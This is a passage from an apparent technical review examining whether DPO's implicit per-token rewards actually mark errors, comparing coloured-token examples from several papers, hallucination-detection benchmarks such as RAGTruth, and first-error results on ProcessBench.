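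Rafailov and colleagues called their result an early sign, but later papers often dropped the qualification. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of training methods, describes their paper as demonstrating that DPO "was capable of performing token-level credit assignment". Liu and colleagues, in an appendix to their study of database queries, cite it as evidence that DPO's reward reaches the key tokens of a response. *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning* cites it together with a paper on mathematical reasoning as work that has "shown" that DPO models can learn token-level rewards, and describes the earlier experiments as mainly about math, although Rafailov and colleagues used Reddit summaries.

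Some of these citations conflate two claims that need different support. Zhao and colleagues cite the paper for the claim that DPO implicitly learns a reward for each token, which the derivation alone is enough to support. The claim that those rewards are low at mistakes is about trained models, and the paper's only support for it is the coloured summaries.

Other researchers produced coloured examples, with mixed results. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) uses the DPO token reward as a baseline on grade-school math problems and colours solutions to compare it with a new method. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) is less favourable to DPO. In its coloured pair of responses, the DPO rewards are nearly uniform across tokens, though several wrong tokens, such as the number "13", get lower ones.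 That pair is the only token-level evidence in the section, which is titled "Quantitative analysis of credit assignment". The section's numbers measure how often the preferred response gets the higher total reward, and by what margin.

None of these papers repeated the Reddit test on a larger set of altered summaries or reported how often the lowest reward fell on a planted word. Extending the test would have taken little compute. Rafailov and colleagues held out about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 3,200, for validation, and scoring a summary takes one pass through each of two small models. The later studies that reported numbers for token rewards, including the ProcessBench comparison by Gao and colleagues, used other kinds of text and other labels, so they don't show how often the lowest reward falls on a planted error in a summary.

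## Which tokens get the credit when later papers look?

Several groups have since repeated the Reddit demonstration on other kinds of text, colouring each token by its implicit reward. Most did so to show that plain DPO divides credit badly and that their own training method does better. Four of these comparisons describe their examples well enough to examine. In three of them, the rival method also takes its rewards from the log ratio and differs from plain DPO only in its training. When such a rival's colouring looks good, it supports the idea that a log ratio can locate errors, even though it counts against plain DPO.

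### Math solutions that diverge at a chosen step

In an ordinary training pair, the right and wrong solutions to a math problem usually differ from the first line onward, so DPO gets little information about which difference mattered. In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built pairs that differ only after a chosen step.

Lu and colleagues started with a model that could already solve many math problems and had it answer each training problem until they had one solution with the right final answer and one with a wrong one. This gave about 13,000 ordinary pairs. To make a step-controlled pair, they took one of the right solutions, kept everything up to a randomly chosen intermediate step, and had the model repeatedly rewrite the rest at a raised temperature until a continuation reached a wrong final answer. Raising the temperature makes the model pick unlikely tokens more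 often, which produces more mistakes. A sudden jump in temperature produced garbled text, so they began at 1.1 and added 0.05 with each new step, up to 1.4. The method assumes that a solution with the right answer also has the right steps. They checked 369 steps from 87 such solutions and found two errors.

Step-Controlled DPO applies the DPO loss only to the steps after the split, but this doesn't change the loss, because the shared steps before the split have equal log ratios in both solutions and would cancel anyway. The method is therefore ordinary DPO with a different mix of training pairs, and any improvement in its token rewards comes from the pairs. The split also doesn't show exactly where the error is, since the first mistake may come several steps later.

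Lu and colleagues coloured five flawed solutions by token reward, once using a plain DPO model and once using a step-controlled model. One GSM8K solution calculates "4 less than a dozen" as 4 × (12 − 4) = 32 instead of 12 − 4 = 8. A MATH problem asks for the remainder when $8 \cdot 10^{18} + 1^{18}$ is divided by 9. Since $10^{18}$ leaves a remainder of 1, the answer is the remainder of 8 × 1 + 1 = 9, which is 0. The solution adds 8 and 1 instead of multiplying them, so it takes the remainder of 8 + 1 + 1. They report that the step-controlled model highlights the wrong expression in both cases, while plain DPO doesn't.

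They report the same result for three more solutions in an appendix. One is a program that adds four damaged magazines to a total before subtracting them. Another uses an equation that gives a boy 12 pencils instead of 24, and the last wrongly equates 101 with 5k for k = 20.

The magazine picture seems to be weaker evidence than its caption suggests. The highlighting appears to fall on pieces of variable names, such as "magaz" and "fr", and none appears to fall on the mistaken "+ 4". The captions use the same "darker is higher" key as the Reddit figure. Taken literally, that key would mean that the step-controlled model rewards the errors and that plain DPO does better by leaving them pale.

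The two models may not have had the same amount of training data either. For one of the models in the study, Lu and colleagues trained plain DPO on about 12,000 pairs and Step-Controlled DPO on about 30,000. They also trained plain DPO on 30,000 pairs for a fair comparison of accuracy, but they don't say which of the two plain models they used for the pictures. All five solutions contain errors, so the pictures can't show how often the step-controlled model highlights parts of a correct solution.

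Despite these doubts, the experiment suggests a reason to expect better rewards from pairs of solutions that share a beginning, because DPO has fewer tokens to which it can assign the difference in reward.

### Line breaks and dollar amounts

The criticism that DPO rewards formatting comes from *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, which presents an alternative called Q-RM. Q-RM learns from the same kind of pairs, but instead of using the log ratio, it scores each token directly with a separate network. Training pushes the preferred answer's average score above the rejected answer's.

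To make the training pairs, the researchers sampled 108 answers to each problem from nine Llama and Qwen models and paired correct answers with incorrect ones. This gave 45,364 pairs for GSM8K. They compared Q-RM with a DPO-RM that started from the same 70-billion-parameter model and trained for one pass over the same data, with β set to 0.2.

Their main example is a GSM8K problem about a discount. The amounts fit a 5% discount on $140, which is $7 and leaves $133. The incorrect "$135" would follow from subtracting $5 instead. The DPO-RM gives large rewards to the line breaks in both the chosen and the rejected answer but does not highlight "$135", "$7" or "$133". Q-RM gives a high reward to "0.05" and a low one to "$135".

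Two of the three oversights may not be mistakes. Once an answer contains "0.05 × 140 =", nearly every continuation has 7 and then 133, so those tokens barely change the expected reward and should score close to zero. Missing "$135" is more serious, unless an earlier word had already determined that the answer would subtract five dollars. The clearest failure is that line breaks received large rewards in both a right answer and a wrong one, since a line break rarely changes the chance that an answer is right.

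The display may exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers rescaled the rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose a 100-token answer has three line breaks with a reward of +1 each, one wrong number with a reward of −0.2, and 96 other tokens with a reward of 0. After rescaling, the line breaks score about +5.6, the wrong number −1.3 and the other tokens −0.2. The wrong number still has the lowest reward, so a rule that flagged the token with the lowest reward would find it. But it would look almost blank on a colour scale that stretches to 5.6.

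An appendix adds nine more coloured GSM8K problems, with Llama-2-70B-Chat as the starting point for both reward models. One asks for the original price of a book that cost $19.50 after a 25% discount, and another for the price of two cars when one is 40% cheaper. The appendix has no commentary on the individual pictures and no count of successes. Even in problems this simple, it can be unclear where an error is. In one, Liam is 16 and two years ago was twice Vince's age, so Vince was 7 then and is 9 now. A solution that stopped at 7 would be missing a step but contain no false calculation, so the error would have to be assigned to the statement of the final answer.

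Q-RM's token rewards look cleaner than the DPO-RM's, but Q-RM ranked whole responses less accurately. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, the DPO-RM picked the better response in 84.7% of the reasoning pairs and Q-RM in 82.2%, and the DPO-RM also led in the other three categories. Q-RM worked better for training. When the researchers used each reward model to train a small model on GSM8K and MATH with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, average accuracy reached 52.6% with Q-RM and 48.0% with the DPO-RM.

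The benefit of training with the DPO-RM was uncertain. Under PPO, it did 1.3 points better than a model that scores only whole answers, but under REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, it did 1.0 point worse. If its token rewards reliably marked the decisive steps, we might expect a more consistent advantage.

### Nearly uniform rewards

Plain DPO's token rewards show hardly any pattern in the comparison by Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions with responses of varying quality, and coloured the tokens of one held-out pair by reward. The prompt asks the model to sort 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order and give the first number in the new order.

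Plain DPO's rewards are nearly uniform, though lower on several wrong tokens such as "13", and Jiang and colleagues conclude that they fail to capture the difference between the responses. Their own model, trained with a method called BMC, gives high rewards to phrases such as "descending order" and penalizes the wrong tokens more clearly.

By the theory's standard, plain DPO's picture is arguably better, because it is nearly flat except for dips at the wrong tokens. The phrase "descending order" repeats the prompt and could easily appear in a response that got the order wrong, so a high reward there is little evidence that the response is correct.

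BMC's token rewards are also sharper partly because of its training. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 improve each losing response with as few changes as possible, then trained on the original and edited versions as a pair. In the loss, they weighted the tokens that differ between the two versions two to three times as heavily as the others. Both changes focus training on particular tokens, and the resulting rewards are still log ratios. BMC ranked held-out pairs only slightly better than plain DPO, giving the preferred response the higher total reward in 73.6% of them, compared with 72.2% for DPO.

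Some of the uniformity could come from the colour scale. Jiang and colleagues used β = 0.01 for their own method on this data and tried values from 0.01 to 0.1 for plain DPO. At 0.01, a token that training made ten times less likely has a reward of only −0.02. On a fixed colour scale, such rewards could look uniform even if the token probabilities had changed a great deal.

### Rewards with the wrong sign

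Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, report the most damaging examples. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with plain DPO on pairs of its own responses, ranked by another reward model. They then looked at single tokens in answers to three prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. Their caption, unlike those in *Step-Controlled DPO*, makes the direction of the scale clear, with red for positive rewards and blue for negative ones.

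The first prompt asks for the word "Test" with only its first letter capitalized, but plain DPO gives a positive reward to a response that capitalizes the whole word. The right answer to the second prompt is "one dog", and plain DPO gives a positive reward to a wrong answer. The response to the third prompt correctly answers 4, but plain DPO doesn't reward it.

A positive reward on a wrong token is worse than a missing highlight. It is also harder to dismiss as an effect of where zero falls, because ordinary tokens average slightly below zero. The "4" is weaker evidence, because if the reference model would almost always have answered 4, the token changes expectations very little and its reward should be close to zero.

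T-REG itself gets all three signs right. During training, it adds a second source of token rewards by asking the reference model to rewrite an answer, once to make it better and once to make it worse. Tokens that are more probable under the first request than under the second get a positive score, and T-REG pushes the DPO model's log ratios towards these scores.

Zhou and colleagues also tried DPO's own token rewards as the second source. On AlpacaEval 2, the model's win rate, adjusted for response length, was 47.0% with plain DPO, 49.8% with DPO's token rewards and 50.8% with the rewriting method. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult user requests, the figures were 35.9%, 36.9% and 40.3%. DPO's rewards therefore seem to carry some information useful for training, although the gain on Arena-Hard was small and neither benchmark tests whether the rewards fall on errors. Zhou and colleagues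 list the lack of quantitative results on token rewards as a limitation and say they know of no benchmark for evaluating such rewards.

### Where the four comparisons agree

| Rival method | Plain DPO model | Examples described | What plain DPO did | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Controlled DPO | Math model, version not stated | Five wrong solutions from GSM8K and MATH | Left the errors without a highlight | The expression 4 × (12 − 4), the added remainders and three other errors |
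| Q-RM | Large Llama model trained on math pairs | One GSM8K pair, plus nine problems in an appendix | Gave large rewards to line breaks in both answers | "$135", "$7" and "$133" |
| BMC | Model trained on UltraFeedback | One pair about sorting numbers | Gave nearly equal rewards, with lower ones on some wrong tokens | Phrases such as "descending order" |
| T-REG | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Three Chatbot Arena prompts | Gave positive rewards to two wrong answers | The correct "4" |

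In all four comparisons, plain DPO misses tokens that the researchers consider decisive, but where the reward goes instead varies. It goes to formatting only in the Q-RM example, and only Zhou and colleagues report rewards with the wrong sign. In the number-sorting example, plain DPO lowers the reward of some wrong tokens, as the theory predicts.

These findings could be compatible. If most tokens have similar rewards and a few have extreme ones, a picture that includes the extreme tokens will look uneven and one that doesn't will look flat. The researchers also used different models, data and colour scales, so we can't tell from the pictures whether a single DPO model would produce all of these patterns.

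Zhao and colleagues, apparently citing Q-RM's line-break example, describe a tendency to favour punctuation as well as line breaks, which they attribute to early training. The original discussion of that example mentions only line breaks.

In each comparison, the researchers were presenting a competing method, so they had a reason to choose examples in which plain DPO did badly. If plain DPO and a rival each located half of all errors, independently of each other, the rival would succeed where plain DPO failed in a quarter of all examples, and researchers could find five such cases by colouring about twenty solutions. Jiang and colleagues say they sampled their pair from held-out data, but don't say whether it was the first pair they drew. The other three papers don't explain how the researchers chose their examples.

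### The search for a count

To check whether the line breaks are typical, researchers could take the highest-scoring tokens from a few hundred responses and count how many are line breaks, punctuation marks or parts of stock phrases. They would then compare each type's share of those tokens with its share of the whole text, because a type that makes up a tenth of the text should make up about a tenth of the top scores by chance. None of the four comparisons reports such a count. The Q-RM researchers had 787 test pairs from GSM8K, but used them to measure how often each reward model ranked the right answer higher.

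Jiang and colleagues made one measurement across many tokens. They grouped the words that differ between an original response and its edited version into spans, then averaged the trained model's probabilities at each position in the span. In the losing responses, the first token of a span tended to have a low probability and the later ones much higher probabilities. This fits the idea that the evidence of an error is concentrated where the error begins. But they didn't divide the trained model's probabilities by the reference model's, and the reference model may have given the same tokens low probabilities before DPO began.

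*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) comes closest to providing a count, and it wasn't promoting a token-reward method. It trained versions of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with several values of β, then averaged the log ratio for each token in the model's vocabulary over the validation data. Most tokens became somewhat less probable, and a small portion changed far more than the rest. That portion was larger at smaller values of β.

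An average of this kind can reveal credit that a token receives regardless of context. If line breaks received high rewards after right and wrong steps alike, their average would be high. A reward that tracked correctness could be much harder to see in the average. For example, the token "13" might score −0.5 where it is wrong and +0.5 where it is right, and its average would be zero if the two cases were equally common.

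We would therefore expect this uneven distribution if part of the reward followed word choice or formatting. But some tokens may appear mostly in bad responses and deserve a low average, so the unevenness doesn't prove that. The averages also can't show whether the extreme tokens have the highest rewards within individual responses.

The studies used different values of β, which matters when comparing their pictures. The DPO-RM in the Q-RM study used 0.2, Lu and colleagues used 0.1 or 0.5 depending on the model, and Jiang and colleagues searched between 0.01 and 0.1. Liu, Liu and Cohan found the best AlpacaEval 2 scores at 0.01 for their Mistral model and 0.02 for a Llama-2 model, and the Llama-2 model stopped producing usable text at 0.005. A developer who tunes β for writing quality may therefore get more extreme token rewards than most of these pictures show.

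## Does the reward mark the spans that people label as errors or hallucinations?

Measuring how often the reward finds errors requires text in which people have already marked them. Such text exists for summaries, translations, dialogue and answers based on retrieved documents, but no published study appears to have compared a DPO model's log ratios with the human-marked spans in any of them. The one direct test uses image captions and has labels only for object names, so the evidence on ordinary text is indirect.

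### Objects that are not in the picture

Vision-language models, which write text about images, often mention objects that the image doesn't contain. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured whether preference training lowers the probability of those words in particular. Lee had an open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, describe 500 photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have labelled the objects in each picture. A standard program called CHAIR then compared the object words in the captions with the labels, using a table of synonyms. Of the 3,711 object mentions in the captions, 534 (14%) named something that wasn't in the photograph.

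Lee then ran five other models over the same captions. Other groups had trained all five from LLaVA-1.5-7B on preference pairs with DPO or a similar loss. At the first token of each object word, Lee subtracted the original model's log probability from the trained model's. This difference is the implicit token reward without the constant β.

| Model | Source of the preference pairs | Average log ratio, real objects | Average log ratio, missing objects | Gap | Gap with the wrong picture |
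|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | Feedback from open AI models | −2.70 | −6.92 | 4.21 | 0.85 |
| CHAIR-DPO | CHAIR's own scores | −0.03 | −0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| POVID | Rejected captions with synthetic errors | +0.12 | −0.30 | 0.42 | 1.04 |
| CSR | The model's own ratings, adjusted by an image-matching model | +0.05 | −0.27 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| HA-DPO | Rejected captions with inserted hallucinations | −0.03 | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

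All five models have lower rewards at missing objects than at real ones, as the theory predicts, but only RLAIF-V has a large gap. It typically gives a missing object about a thousandth of the probability that the original model did, and a real object about a fifteenth. CHAIR-DPO gives missing objects 58% of their original probability and real ones 97%.

The last column of the table shows a control in which Lee kept the captions and labels but gave the models a different photograph from the set. If the log ratio depends on what is in the picture, the gap should shrink, because the new picture mostly doesn't contain the "real" objects either. RLAIF-V's gap shrank by four-fifths, CHAIR-DPO's stayed the same, and the other three models had larger gaps with the wrong picture than with the right one.

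Those four models may have learned which words tend to be wrong in captions generally. For example, if captions of street scenes often mention a handbag that isn't in the picture, a model can lower the probability of "handbag" in all captions, including those of pictures that contain one. A word's position in the caption could also explain part of the gap. Longer captions mention more objects that aren't in the picture, so the wrong words may cluster towards the end, where training may have changed the probabilities for other reasons.

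CHAIR-DPO had the best chance of doing well, because its training pairs used the same kind of label as the test. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) ranked captions by the share of mentioned objects that the image lacked. But the model learned only which whole captions ranked higher, and a model can produce higher-ranked captions by avoiding risky words altogether. HA-DPO, which learned from planted errors, had the smallest gap on the errors that LLaVA made by itself. This result is weak evidence against using planted errors as training data, because HA-DPO also changed the model's behaviour the least of the four that Lee studied in detail.

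RLAIF-V's result is the strongest evidence so far that a log ratio can pick out natural errors. The original model made these errors itself, in captions it wrote by always choosing the most probable token. Section 1's theory predicts a smaller drop at such habitual mistakes, but the drop in RLAIF-V was still large.

Even so, RLAIF-V would be awkward to use as an error detector. It lowered the log probability of real objects too, so a threshold at zero would probably flag many of them. Lee also found that it lowered the log probability of the end-of-text marker by 9.5 at the ends of sentences, which makes its own captions longer. That drop is larger than the average at a missing object, so the lowest reward in a typical caption may fall on the end-of-text marker.

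Lee reported averages, not how often a missing object scored below the real objects in the same caption, so the gaps can't be converted into an AUROC. Lee also scored only one token per object word. If an earlier word leads to the mistake, such as "holding" in "a man holding an umbrella", the dip could fall on that word, which Lee didn't score. The published CSR model comes from a second round of training, so the reference model in that round may have been the output of the first round instead of LLaVA.

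The study also shows why a fall in hallucinations doesn't prove that the token rewards are in the right places. RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO reduced the share of wrong object mentions in their own captions from 14.4% to 3.4% and 3.9%, although their gaps differ by a factor of eight. Both also named fewer of the objects in the pictures. When Lee made the original model stop writing early enough to name as few real objects as each trained model, this alone reproduced 61% of RLAIF-V's improvement and 77% of CHAIR-DPO's.

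The improvement that early stopping couldn't reproduce was 4.3 points for RLAIF-V, 2.4 for CHAIR-DPO, 1.3 for CSR and zero for HA-DPO. The token-level gaps put the models in the same order. Four models are too few to establish a relationship, but we'd expect this order if the gap reflected a real ability to tell right objects from wrong ones.

### Clinical terms and single words of a translation

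Two experiments on text used software-generated labels. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, paired chest X-ray reports with falsified versions, which a language model wrote under instructions to change at most two or three words per sentence. Another program tagged the medical terms, such as findings and anatomical locations.

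They then scored every report with three models that shared a reference model. One was trained with plain DPO, one with MMedPO, which weights pairs by clinical importance, and one with their own method, FIRE-MPO, which applies the reward only to the words that differ between the two responses. The winner for each correct report was the model that gave the medical terms the highest total log ratio, and the winner for each falsified report was the model that gave them the lowest. Each model would win a third of the time by chance.

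Plain DPO won on 14.0% of the correct reports and 16.5% of the falsified ones, while FIRE-MPO won on 59.0% and 58.4%. On the non-medical words, each of the three models won close to a third of the time, so FIRE-MPO's lead doesn't come from larger changes to every word.

A win rate measures only whether one model's rewards were more extreme than another's on the same words, so DPO could have the lowest win rate and still give its lowest reward to the false word in every report. The tagged terms in a falsified report also include every medical term that the rewriting left unchanged, so many of them are correct. FIRE-MPO was trained directly on the differing words, which gave it an obvious advantage.

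Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues compared models because they consider log ratios at different positions in a response incomparable. Each log ratio includes a change in expected future reward, which varies with position. This is a good objection to reading the log ratio as the judge's rating of a word, but it matters less for locating errors, because there a researcher wants to find the change in expected reward.

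Comparing two tokens that follow the same text avoids the objection, since the expected reward before the choice is the same for both. Feng, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this for translation in *MT-RewardTree*. They took a translation model's two most probable next tokens and had the model complete the sentence three times from each. COMETKiwi, a program that estimates translation quality, scored the completions, and the token whose completions scored higher on average counted as the better choice. Feng and colleagues held out 200 of these token pairs for each of six translation directions, to and from English for German, Chinese and Russian.

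After Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct was trained with DPO on ordinary pairs, in which the two translations need not share a beginning, the better token got the higher reward in 57.4% of the held-out choices. With pairs that branched after a shared beginning, the figure rose to 66.0%. Guessing would get 50%, so on 1,200 choices even 57.4% is clearly better than chance, though not by enough to be useful. A Llama model of similar size, trained on the branching pairs, reached only 57.8%.

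The improvement from shared beginnings quantifies what the coloured pictures in *Step-Controlled DPO* only suggested. Feng and colleagues achieved this improvement by changing the training pairs while keeping the loss the same.

They also ranked the whole translations in the held-out pairs, using a sum that gave early tokens more weight. The Qwen model trained on branching pairs chose the better translation in 86.3% of pairs and the better token at the branch in 66.0%. Much of its ability to rank the translations therefore came from later tokens. Some of this reliance on later tokens is legitimate, because the two completions can differ in quality for reasons unrelated to the branch. Some of the token labels are probably wrong too, since each is based on three random completions and an automatic score.

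### Text that people have already marked

RAGTruth is the largest suitable collection of labeled spans. Niu and colleagues collected 17,790 responses from six language models that answered questions, summarized articles and described structured data. Annotators marked 14,289 spans that contradicted the source or had no support in it. Itkin (2026) reports in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* that the median span is five tokens long and that 5.6% of all words are hallucinated. Four of the six models are open, and Snel and Oh found 6,857 spans in the open models' responses. A researcher could therefore train one of these models with DPO and score the mistakes marked in its own responses.

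Another dataset suits DPO even better because it has both preferences to train on and labeled spans to test against. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had people mark spans of long answers as irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, incorrect or unverifiable. They also collected preferences between whole answers to the same questions. Training DPO on the preferences and comparing its token rewards with the marked spans would test the idea in its original form.

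FRANK, a set of news summaries that Pagnoni and colleagues published in 2021, is less precise. Its annotators judged each sentence and named the type of error, so it can show only whether the reward finds the sentences that contain errors. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) labels spans in dialogue replies based on a given document, in summaries, and in descriptions of data. Some of its errors came from models and others from people who edited correct texts. Detectors trained on the edited errors did poorly on the models' own, which is another reason not to rely on planted errors alone.

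People often disagree about where an error is, which limits how well any scorer can do. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked errors in the same summaries, one marking 176 spans and the other 154. Scored against the first group's spans, the second group had an F1 of 0.199 on a strict measure of overlap and 0.340 on a lenient one. GPT-4o scored 0.092 and 0.192. A token reward with a strict F1 of 0.2 on these summaries would therefore do about as well as the second group of people.

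*Ask a Local* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas et al., 2025) gives an example in which annotators could mark different spans. Asked what Petra van Staveren won a gold medal for, a model answered that "Petra van Stoveren" won a silver medal at the 2008 Olympics in Beijing. She won gold in Los Angeles in 1984. One annotator might mark the misspelled surname, another "silver", a third the year and place, and a fourth the whole sentence, because it never names the event.

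Stricter instructions help annotators agree. For *DEEPO* (2026), a study of vision-language models, two trained annotators marked unsupported objects, attributes, counts and relations in 600 wrong outputs from two benchmarks. Their guidelines excluded function words such as articles. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.81 on the other.

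*DEEPO* used these labels to check a different token signal, a training weight based on the model's uncertainty. The marked tokens made up 6.4% and 7.1% of the text on the two benchmarks and received 10.7% and 12.1% of the total training weight. That is about 1.7 times their share of the text, but unmarked tokens still received almost nine-tenths of the weight. The same calculation would work for DPO rewards and make the results easy to compare.

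### The first token of a hallucinated span

A reward that drops only where an error begins scores worse against labels that cover whole phrases. The labels in RAGTruth are strongly clustered. By Itkin's figures, a word is marked 90.2% of the time when the previous word is marked, and 0.6% of the time when it isn't.

Snel and Oh avoided this problem by scoring the first token of each span separately. They used answers by Mistral-7B-Instruct and three Llama-2 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, gave an AUROC of about 0.8 on first tokens.

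The advantage of first tokens over later ones held for all four models and for first, second and later spans in an answer. But the first-token result varied widely between answers, so a high average doesn't mean that entropy finds the start of every span.

A signal concentrated in the first token is close to what the theory of the DPO reward predicts, but entropy isn't a reward. Entropy is high whenever many continuations are plausible, whether or not the chosen one is wrong. Once the model has written a false surname, the rest of the false story is easier to predict, so entropy falls.

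The reference model's uncertainty complicates any test of DPO rewards. Zhao and colleagues measured how much each token's reward varied between checkpoints in the second half of DPO training and found a rank correlation of 0.86 with the reference model's entropy at the same position. The reward therefore tends to be least stable where the reference model is uncertain, and Snel and Oh found that models tend to be uncertain at the first token of a hallucinated span.

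So the theory predicts the dip where the measurement is noisiest. A test could fail because of the noise even if training had taught the model something about the errors. It could also succeed for the wrong reason, because flagging tokens with large rewards in either direction would tend to pick out uncertain positions, where many hallucinations begin. A DPO reward would therefore need to beat entropy's 0.8 on first tokens before anyone could credit the preference training.

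Zhao and colleagues' method for reducing noise would be risky in an error detector. Their analysis favours giving less credit to tokens where the reward varies most, and they use entropy as a guide to that variation. Training this way improved their benchmark results, but in a search for hallucinations it could suppress the first token of a hallucinated span, which is the one most worth flagging.

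### Detectors that compare models

The DPO reward is one of several scores that compare two models' probabilities for the same text. These scores are meant to cancel out low probabilities that both models share, such as those for a rare but correct name, and leave the differences that reflect what only one model has learned.

Creo and colleagues tried this without any preference training. They used a family of small models, each trained on a single language, and assumed that the model for the relevant language would give a local falsehood a lower probability than the others would. Their example is the claim that Philip II was the last Habsburg king of Spain. Most models treat this claim as plausible, but one trained on Spanish text should favor Charles II. The log ratio of the Spanish model's probability to the others' is then negative at "Philip", as a DPO reward should be at an error.

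Their score for each word weights this difference and the average surprise of all the models almost equally. An instruction-following model chose which language model counted as local, then extended the flagged words into spans. The test set had human-marked answers in 14 languages.

The average overlap with the human spans (shared length divided by total length covered) was 0.31, compared with about 0.3 from marking every word as wrong. Overlap was highest for Italian, at 0.42, and lowest for Mandarin, at 0.13. Other methods reached about 0.6. The scores did order the text better than chance, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.42, compared with zero from marking everything.

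Part of the weakness may come from how Creo and colleagues turned scores into spans. They tuned the threshold on English, and the best setting flagged any word scoring more than 0.016 standard deviations above the average for its answer, which would be about half the words. Choosing a threshold for a DPO reward would also be difficult, because few of its token values are close enough to zero or far enough from it to suggest an obvious cut-off.

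Other detectors also use comparisons, but learn from labels. *CORTEX* (2026) compares a model's internal states when it processes an answer with and without the retrieved documents. A small classifier learns from labelled tokens which changes indicate a hallucination, and a second step smooths the scores because neighbouring tokens usually share a label.

The score in *TruthLens* (2026) looks more like a DPO reward. It is based on the log probability of a special token, minus a constant, at each object word in an image caption. *TruthLens* trains the model with a target of 1 for each object that is in the image and 0 for each one that is not, whereas CHAIR-DPO learned from the same kind of information added up over whole captions.

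### Learning from marked translation errors

If DPO could learn where errors are from whole-response preferences, telling the model their locations would help less. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) compared DPO with training that gives the model error locations, using translations from English to German and from Chinese to English. Annotators had marked the wrong spans in translations by many systems and graded how serious each error was.

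The method it introduced, Training with Annotations, lowers the probability of each marked span. It penalizes the span as a whole, so the model can learn which tokens within the span to make less likely. It raises the probability of unmarked text before the first error and ignores unmarked text after it, since that text continues from a mistake.

The researchers tried many ways of turning the same data into preference pairs for DPO. The best one always used the human reference translation as the preferred output and the system translation with the worst total error score as the rejected output. Training with Annotations produced better translations than DPO in both directions.

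This suggests that the spans held information that DPO didn't extract from the totals. But the comparison measured translation quality, not where DPO's rewards fell. DPO's pairs may also have put it at a disadvantage, because a human reference and a poor machine translation usually differ in most of their words. Pairs that differed only at the marked errors would have been a fairer test of whether DPO can locate them.

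### The scores of trained detectors

Itkin's study of RAGTruth provides a useful comparison for a future test of DPO rewards. Each detector scores every word without access to the model that wrote the answer. The signals include whether the word appears in the source, the probability a small language model assigns to it, and whether another model classifies the sentence as supported by the source.

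| Detector | Information used for each word | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best single signal | One number | 0.641 |
| Logistic regression | 33 signals at that word | 0.730 |
| Small neural network | The same 33 signals | 0.765 |
| Recurrent network | The 33 signals at every word in the answer | 0.840 |

A DPO reward is also one number per token, so 0.641 is the fairest first target. Reading neighbouring words gives a large gain because the labels cluster, so a weak token signal can become more useful when combined with the signals around it. In a separate comparison, signals from a model's attention scored 0.73 with a simple classifier and 0.838 with a recurrent network. A recurrent network might also help if the DPO reward dips only at the start of each span.

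A detector with a high AUROC on RAGTruth still raises many false alarms, because hallucinated words are rare. The recurrent network's F1 was about 0.24 at a threshold of 0.5, compared with about 0.11 for flagging every word. Larger trained detectors do better on this kind of measure. Itkin reports a span F1 of 58.9% for LettuceDetect, which has 395 million parameters, and 58.3% for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters trained to mark spans by reinforcement learning.

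Short errors are still difficult to detect, even for recent detectors. In *SOPO*, published in October 2026, a detector trained with explanations of its mistakes reached an F1 of 0.557 on faulty logical phrases that made up 0.5% to 1% of a text, compared with 0.309 for a detector trained with a standard reinforcement learning method.

The detectors often did worst on texts with exactly one hallucinated span, because they also flagged correct passages. Their best F1 on these texts was 0.584. The theory's prediction for a DPO reward is simplest in this case, with one clear dip at the hallucinated span and ordinary values elsewhere.

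## Does the reward find the first wrong step in a math solution?

Math is the only subject in which several groups have tested DPO-style rewards against errors marked by people. They used ProcessBench, which requires the reward to find only the first wrong step, not the exact word. DPO reward models with about 8 billion parameters reach an average first-error F1 of 42 or 43 out of 100, and smaller ones score between 27 and 32. Most of these scores are better than guessing, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human step labels scores 56.

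### Four base models and one kind of training pair

Gao and colleagues ran the most complete test. They started from four base models with about 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B). They tuned each one on about 230,000 worked answers in math, coding and science, which set out the reasoning under tags such as ASSESS, ADVANCE and VERIFY. Each tuned model then wrote five solutions to each training problem, and a program checked the final answers. If some of the five were right and some wrong, they kept one of each as a pair. They trained a copy of each tuned model on these pairs with DPO and kept the original as the reference model.

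They set β to 0.05, following Yuan and colleagues. With β this small, DPO changes the model a lot. To give the correct solution a 95% chance of winning the comparison, its reward must exceed the incorrect one's by about 3, so the total log ratios must differ by 60. If both solutions have 300 tokens and the change is spread evenly, every token of the correct solution becomes about 10% more probable and every token of the incorrect one about 10% less. The loss is just as low if the whole change falls on a few tokens. Yuan and colleagues found that this kind of training makes the model much worse at generating solutions. Their DPO model solved 25.8% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 45.2% before training.

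Gao and colleagues used the step-only score for the ProcessBench results in the table below. They don't say how they chose the threshold, and the choice matters because most step scores are close to 0.5 at this β.

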